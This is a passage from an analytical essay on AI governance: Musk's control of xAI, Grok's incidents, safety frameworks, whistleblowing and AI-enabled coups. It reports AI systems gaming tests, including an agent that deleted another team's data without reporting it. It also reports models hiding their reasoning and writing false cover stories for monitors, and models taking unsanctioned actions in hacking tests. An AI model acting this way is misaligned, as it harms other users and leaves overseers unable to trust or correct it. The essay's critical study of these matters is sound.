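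The government could do more. SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and has large contracts with NASA and the Pentagon, so officials could pressure Musk even without a law on AI. But they might use that power for reasons unrelated to safety, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Musk has also served as a senior adviser to the president, which could make officials slower to confront him.

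In early 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI and robotics. *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes his reason: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." That would be a better arrangement than the one at SpaceX, where he has more than three times that share of the votes. To meet his own standard there, he would have to give up most of his extra votes and the rule that lets only Class B holders remove him.

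## xAI's safety record under Musk

Musk has the votes to overrule everyone else at xAI, so the company's conduct is a fair guide to how he uses that power. In the eight months from May 2025, its Grok chatbot brought up "white genocide" in a reply about baseball, praised Adolf Hitler, looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and edited pictures of real people to undress them. None of these incidents was the kind of catastrophe MIRI fears, but they show who checks a change to Grok before release and how quickly xAI acts when something goes wrong.

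### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours.

Grok's comments about "white genocide" came from a change to its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized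 modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

xAI had used the same explanation in February, when someone told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Even if both explanations are true, they are not reassuring. A company that lets one employee rewrite a public chatbot's instructions overnight, three months after a similar incident, has weak practical control of its own product.

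After the May incident, xAI reversed the edit and promised extra checks. It also posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Publishing the prompts was the more useful change, because it let outsiders see some of the instructions behind Grok's behaviour.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

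xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a somewhat different cause. It said that a software update had revived old instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. By its account the update was live for 16 hours. Both sets of instructions pushed Grok in the same direction, so each may have contributed.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. If so, a developer cannot predict the effect of a new sentence in the prompt by reading it, and has to test it on the kinds of posts Grok will answer. The checks that xAI promised in May were meant to stop unauthorised edits, so they did not protect against an authorised update that nobody had tested well enough.

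### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after those posts. Users soon noticed that it looked for Musk's opinion before answering some political questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and the Palestinians concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). When another user demanded a one-word answer on the same conflict, Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Gaza" and "Hamas". The Decoder reports that it did no such thing when someone asked for the best type of mango.

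Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from the model's visible reasoning: "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Willison (2025), an independent researcher who reproduced the searches, called the behaviour "extraordinary".

On 15 July xAI explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis, six days after the release.

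The explanation is plausible, since the published instructions did not tell Grok to consult Musk. But it is a problem for Musk's theory that a truth-seeking AI would be safe, because the model inferred who was in charge and adopted his opinions without being told to. A new line in the prompt may hide this tendency without removing it. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulation by users.

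### Sexualised images of real people

The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when X users discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. They used it to undress women and children and posted the results publicly.

Estimates of the scale measure different things. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images the group examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the three million were probably legal, such as pictures of adults in swimwear. The number of illegal images is unknown,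 but even a small fraction of three million would be a very large number.

This time xAI could not blame an employee's unauthorised edit, because Grok was using a feature the company had chosen to offer. On 9 January X limited image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers, which reduced the volume but left the tool available to anyone who paid. By 15 January, about three weeks after the trend began, X had told Britain's media regulator that it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts, even though the reporters had said that the people pictured did not consent.

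xAI had written about this kind of abuse months earlier. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists child sexual abuse material among the requests that it tested whether Grok would refuse. Those tests did little good once the company gave users an image tool with weaker limits.

### What can be traced to Musk

Commentators often treat everything Grok does as Musk's wish. The evidence supports this for some episodes much better than for others.

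| Episode | What is known about Musk's part | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies | He had often promoted similar claims about South Africa | That the employee acted for him or hoped to please him |
| Antisemitic posts | In June 2025 he publicly asked for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok | That he approved the instructions or expected the result |
| Searches for his opinions | Grok looked up his posts | That anyone trained it to do so |
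| Sexualised images | He publicly joked about some of the milder images | That he wanted images of undressed people without their consent |

CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had also told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool. Its sources were anonymous, but the complaint fits his public statements that other companies' chatbots are too censored. If the report is right, employees who wanted stricter limits knew that Musk preferred looser ones.

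Musk's direct influence shows more clearly in an ordinary political answer. On 10 July 2025 Grok named polarisation fuelled by misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times found that the next day a new version named low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

So Musk could get an answer he disliked changed overnight. That makes the delay over the images harder to excuse, even if he had no part in causing the problem. He may not have known the scale of the problem at first, and blocking abusive requests is harder than changing one answer. But xAI could have switched off image editing entirely while it worked on a better filter.

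### A late framework with generous limits

xAI's written rules arrived late. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it had joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February 2025, left the limits for dangerous abilities as "X%", to be filled in later. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but the deadline of 10 May passed without one.

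xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a finished Risk Management Framework or a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The model card and the finished framework are both dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. Google had taken about half as long to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

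The framework that xAI (2025) published in August covered malicious use and loss of control, and set two numerical conditions for release.

- **Weapons:** The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, from a test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.
- **Honesty:** The model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

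The first condition is less strict than it sounds. Suppose someone who wants to make a weapon keeps rewording a request, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success. The chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95^*n*,

which passes 50% at the 14th attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI measured the rate across many different questions, so this is only an illustration. But an average also hides which questions get through, and a model that reliably answered the most dangerous 4% would pass.

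The second condition is too weak, because a model could lie to its developers 49% of the time under pressure and still qualify for release. Honesty on this test is also poor evidence that a model will stay under control, since it might answer the questions truthfully and still evade oversight during real work.

Even so, xAI soon exceeded that limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that Grok Code Fast 1, released about a week later, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued in the model card that the model was less capable of dangerous work than Grok 4, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The first argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the second is much weaker, because a coding agent can change files and run programs, and its user needs a truthful account of what it has done.

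xAI might not have broken the letter of its own rules. The framework allowed for cases in which the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks that a particular test had identified. With an exception that broad, though, a number restrains management only as much as management wants it to.

### Who can stop a release

California's SB 53 led xAI to revise the document. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both limits but adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The August version had focused on more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. The new version also assigned periodic audits to "risk owners", the employees responsible for particular dangers.

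The current framework, in effect since 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026), is better in several ways. It adds large-scale manipulation to the risks xAI assesses and requires the company to assess its frontier models fully at least once a year. In 2025 xAI described its models as weaker than a human professional at hacking, but it now accepts that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help. The framework also drops the passage about benefits outweighing a test result and allows xAI to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable".

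But both numerical limits are also gone. The new framework refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as acceptable. xAI had good reason to replace the 50% limit on lying, but it could have chosen a stricter one. Critics can no longer use a model card to show that the company missed its target, because they would first have to guess what the target was. A vague framework also carries less legal risk under SB 53.

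None of the three finished versions of the framework names a person or committee with authority to halt a release. Risk owners are supposed to deal with dangers in advance and watch for incidents, and xAI "may" shut down a system that makes a catastrophe much more likely. The framework doesn't cover a case where a risk owner wants to stop a launch and Musk does not. Musk would almost certainly win because he controls the company, so xAI has no safety veto.

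xAI has at least become more open since Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version to test, with a focus on catastrophic risk. That is a clear improvement on releasing a model and explaining it six weeks later.

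### How often Grok cheats

A company's own tests are more convincing when somebody else can compare the results. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test is for reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

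| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two worst results. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

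The order of the leading models is uncertain, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between those models and Grok. But an average of 50.9% could describe a model that cheats about half the time in every scenario, or one that always cheats in half of them and never in the rest. The second kind would be easier to fix. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, so its rates may not match Gray Swan's.

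Gray Swan is also connected to the winner, OpenAI, through its co-founder Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt the company's releases. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. Its other results do not all favour OpenAI. Two Gemini 4 models best resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Kolter's role is a reason to want a second laboratory to repeat the cheating test, but not a reason to dismiss it.

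A model's score does not by itself prove good or poor command. One Google model scored 8.0% and another 62.8%, although the same executives and shareholders control both. Reinforcement learning often produces reward hacking because it can reward shortcuts, and even careful leaders may fail to remove it, particularly from a small or older model. OpenAI has the best result, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

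What xAI's leaders knew before they released Grok 4.7 would be much more revealing. If their own tests had found a similar rate and Musk had overruled a request for delay, the score would be strong evidence against his command. If they had never run such a test, that would point to negligence. If they had found the problem and limited the model to tasks where cheating did little harm, the release might have been defensible.

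### What made xAI change

Until the image scandal, outside pressure on xAI was mostly weak. Six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. On 19 September, more than two months after the antisemitic posts appeared, the European Commission asked X about them, according to IT-Online. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, but *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the fine was for breaching transparency rules, for example with misleading blue checkmarks, and was unrelated to Grok's answers.

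Governments reacted much faster to the images. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It was not satisfied with X's first reply, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok the weekend before the investigation opened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January, and X announced its wider restrictions the same day. Bonta then formally demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing illegal images.

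So much happened within a few days that nobody can say which government got X to change the product. Their combined pressure probably did, since X had done little before they acted except put the tool behind a paywall. X made the change even though the regulators' argument had not persuaded Musk, who accused Britain of censorship (Belanger, 2026, *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*).

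The threat of a penalty was enough in this case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. But Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* shows that the regulator had not issued a notice of a breach to X or xAI when it answered a public request in early 2026. The European Commission opened its own investigation only on 26 January, after X had announced the restrictions. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation is meant to determine whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, which is closer to the underlying failure than any single image.

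Private companies and courts had less visible effect. Three American senators asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but neither had done so by the time X announced its restrictions. Removal would have hurt X badly, so the possibility may still have influenced it. Advertisers had little leverage because many had already abandoned X in 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. X had sued some of them over what it called an illegal boycott. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised images of herself, but her lawsuit came too late to explain the restrictions.

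The law also has gaps. In February Ofcom (2026) warned that Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of AI chatbot. Its investigation concerned X, where people shared the images, not xAI, which made the model. The regulators could act quickly because the evidence was on a public social network. If xAI built a dangerous model and used it only inside the company, regulators would probably have to rely on the company's own reports or a whistleblower.

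## How staff, outside raters and governance scholars judge these arrangements

If a lab used a dangerous model only inside the company, its employees would probably be the first able to warn anyone. But by early 2024, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked the labs to protect employees who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed.

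Six of the letter's thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. That is decent evidence that they feared retaliation. The letter is much weaker evidence about the danger they warned about, because the signatories didn't describe any particular model and were a tiny part of the two labs' staff.

California's SB 53 has since met some of these demands. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks. But "covered" employees are only those whose job is to assess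 or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law.

The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and it protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger. That last protection comes close to the final request in the 2024 letter, which SB 53 does not grant.

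Neither law gives the employee any say over what happens next. A company could receive a warning, send its monthly updates and release the model anyway, unless a regulator intervened.

### What insiders said in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that he was leaving because both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

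Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had also written that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Another researcher, Marks, similarly said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

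If they are right, Anthropic's leaders understand the danger, which is part of what Yudkowsky demands, but may not act on it. Coxon left a company that was about to list its shares, which suggests he meant what he wrote, although it is unclear how much money he gave up. But the press accounts of his posts don't mention the trust or any occasion when Anthropic's leaders overruled its safety staff. Hubinger's public agreement also counts in Anthropic's favour, since at some companies an employee who endorsed such an attack would expect to lose his job.

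*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

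Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, which is hard to reconcile with what Coxon and Marks said. The accounts may describe different executives, or a chief executive may fear superintelligence in general but be too relaxed about the model due next month.

Other evidence supports parts of the report. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so there is a gap between internal and public models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

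But two dozen sources can't show how many employees are worried. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be far more informative. One good practice the Future of Life Institute suggests is a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A lab could also ask staff whether its strongest model is safe to release, and publish the answers.

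The employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, but this was still a prediction because the models in question had not been released. In August OpenAI had slowed its Astra model over hacking risks, but Anthropic said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

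Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is correct, since OpenAI's unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### What the safety grades measure

Outside raters try to compare companies more systematically. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to give letter grades in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

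| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about top executives (out of 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the press as a last resort (out of 10) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

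Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing, so the grade is narrower than its name implies. On company structure, the experts received a summary of Anthropic's trust that was carried over from 2025 and based on Anthropic's own announcements. The founders' 50.1% share of the votes was not yet public. The summary for OpenAI left out the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The summary for Meta contained only the words "For-profit company" and did not mention Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

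So Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C don't show which company has the stronger safety veto. On that question the order should probably be reversed.

The grades are more useful on whistleblowing. The institute found no separate channel for Anthropic employees to complain about top executives, for example if they think Dario Amodei is misapplying the safety policy. Such a channel may still exist, because the institute gave zero wherever it had no information. Reviewers also marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for treating dissenters worse than their policies promise. An arbitration ruling exposes Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, to a $50,000 fine each time she breaches an agreement not to disparage the company.

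Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies publish, supplemented by a survey that four of these five completed (xAI did not). The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. That is a serious weakness, because a document can describe a safeguard that is switched off, as Anthropic's biological weapons filters were for its contractors. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's listing.

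SaferAI, a French nonprofit, relies on documents even more heavily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that work. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the company has put exemplary measures in place, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

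The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five companies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas. METR read Anthropic's internal risk report and Gray Swan tests models directly, so both depend less on published documents, but neither grades a company's governance.

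The companies have objected only in general terms. After the previous index, in December 2025, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, and OpenAI pointed to the frameworks and evaluations it shares. The American Bazaar reports that xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises a better objection, that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This probably makes the grades harsher for every lab, but it doesn't obviously explain why one lab scores above another.

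### Whether profit wears down a mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a reason to expect companies to become less scrupulous even when their owners are decent people. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they called this "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a high price because it plans to make more money by polluting. An investor would gain an amount *g* from the sale and would pay *m* to prevent the pollution. If the investor alone decided, the sale would fail whenever *m* is greater than *g*. But a small investor's shares decide the outcome only with a tiny probability *p*. The investor keeps the gain from selling in any case, so in this simplified version they refuse only if

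*p* × *m* > *g*.

If *g* is $1,000, *m* is $5,000 and *p* is one in 10,000, an investor weighs a $1,000 gain against 50 cents for the pollution. Nearly everyone sells, and the company pollutes even though most of its owners would have paid to prevent it. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such choices. In a vote, the investor's gain also depends on the outcome, so *p* reduces both sides of the comparison equally and people can vote their conscience.

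OpenAI has faced something close to this bid. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the nonprofit, and the board refused. The takeover route failed because one board held the whole decision and could not tell itself that its choice made no difference. (Musk said he wanted to make OpenAI safer, so he was not a polluter by his own account.)

Pressure from investors reached OpenAI through fundraising. An investor who dislikes what the company is becoming can reason that someone else will supply the money if they don't. OpenAI removed the ceiling on investors' returns in October 2025 and dismantled its mission alignment team the following February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). But the nonprofit kept control of the board, so drift describes what happened to OpenAI's finances much better than it explains who controls the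 company.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School is sceptical for a different reason. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that it is hard to restrain the profit motive even with inventive structures such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Much of his reasoning comes from earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk. Laws and charters often allow directors to protect people other than shareholders, but directors' pay, jobs and reputations mostly depend on shareholders, so they have little reason to protect others at shareholders' expense. He, Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel looked at more than 100 buyouts in American states whose laws let directors consider employees and others. The directors bargained hard for shareholders, and often for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else.

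In November 2026 Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, interviewed Tallarita about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is a hard case for this theory. Amodei risked billions of dollars in revenue, and the main beneficiaries would have been people who owned no Anthropic shares. A follower of Tallarita could answer that the refusal also pleased customers and the researchers Anthropic needs to keep, so it may have served shareholders too. But Amodei could hardly have counted on that when the government was threatening to cut the company off from its suppliers. The case suggests that a secure leader with strong convictions can resist commercial pressure, but it gives no reason to think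 that the next leader would, which is closer to what Tallarita doubts.

Defenders of trusts and nonprofit control think that if profit-minded owners cause the trouble, the answer is to have directors appointed by people who will never share in the profits. Foundations have long controlled some large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that such companies change managers less often and survive longer than others. This is evidence that the structure endures, but only weak evidence that it would stop a dangerous product, because a company can last for a century without being careful.

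OpenAI's restructuring tests whether nonprofit control can last without outside enforcement. In 2024 the nonprofit's own directors, who were supposed to protect its control, were planning to give it up until state officials changed their minds. Danish foundations also answer to a government agency. The defenders seem to be right that ownership without a profit motive can last, as long as someone outside the company can stop the owners from giving it up.

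Frazier is sympathetic to Anthropic's trust and called it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". But he also told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust's power would be valuable if the trustees were good, but investors would find careless trustees just as hard to remove.

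### When the commanders are the danger

In all of these arguments, the main danger is a leader who is too weak or too greedy to stop. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought worry instead about leaders who are too powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a few people in charge of advanced AI could use it to seize control of a country, even a stable democracy.

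They start from the fact that nobody has ever been able to take or hold power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them may refuse or talk. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people all keep quiet is 0.99^*n*, which is below 1% for a plot of 500 people but about 82% for a plot of 20. If AI can do the work of the other 480, the plot becomes much easier to hide, and those 480 people are no longer there to refuse orders.

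They see three ways in which AI could make this possible.

- **Open loyalty:** A head of state or company replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** Someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, including to systems that an army later buys.
- **Exclusive access:** A small group keeps the strongest models to itself and uses them to plan, persuade and hack far better than any opponent.

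The last of these is uncomfortably close to an idea Mills describes, in which labs would keep their frontier models for internal use and sell only limited products based on them. That might protect the public from criminals who would otherwise have access to a model with superhuman hacking skills, but a few executives would still have that access.

Davidson and his co-authors propose that labs train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and log and monitor how their own staff use them. They also want labs to share strong capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to buy AI from more than one supplier. Anthropic has adopted a version of the first proposal. According to the Future of Life Institute, the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values permits the model to refuse instructions to help with an illegitimate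 grab for power, even from Anthropic. Davidson and his co-authors also want outside audits because the people who write such a document can change it.

Mistral, a French developer that releases its models openly, goes further. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open models are the check on it. Mistral had just received the lowest score in the index, so it had an interest in changing the subject, but its worry is fair. Its remedy is much harder to accept, because open models could help people carry out a coup as well as defeat one.

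By contrast, Yudkowsky's standard calls for secrecy and freedom from government interference. A project that met it would be very good at protecting a careful decision to stop, but if its leaders turned out to want power, nobody else could prevent them from taking it.

Part of the conflict disappears if a lab separates the power to stop a model from the power to use it. Many people could safely hold the power to stop it, because an engineer who erases a model may ruin the company but can't use that model to rule a country. Directing a very capable model could require the consent of several people who answer to different bodies, with a log that outsiders can read. xAI has almost the reverse arrangement, since Musk alone holds both powers.

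But Yudkowsky also wants the first careful project to use its AGI to prevent everyone else, including governments, from building a dangerous one. That would take enormous power, and a group that had it could probably do a great deal more. Davidson and his co-authors would want several independent parties to be able to block such a step. Yudkowsky would worry that one of them would block it for a foolish reason, or leak the code during the argument. Which concern should take priority depends on whether a misaligned AI or a corrupt commander is the more likely disaster, and that could differ between labs.
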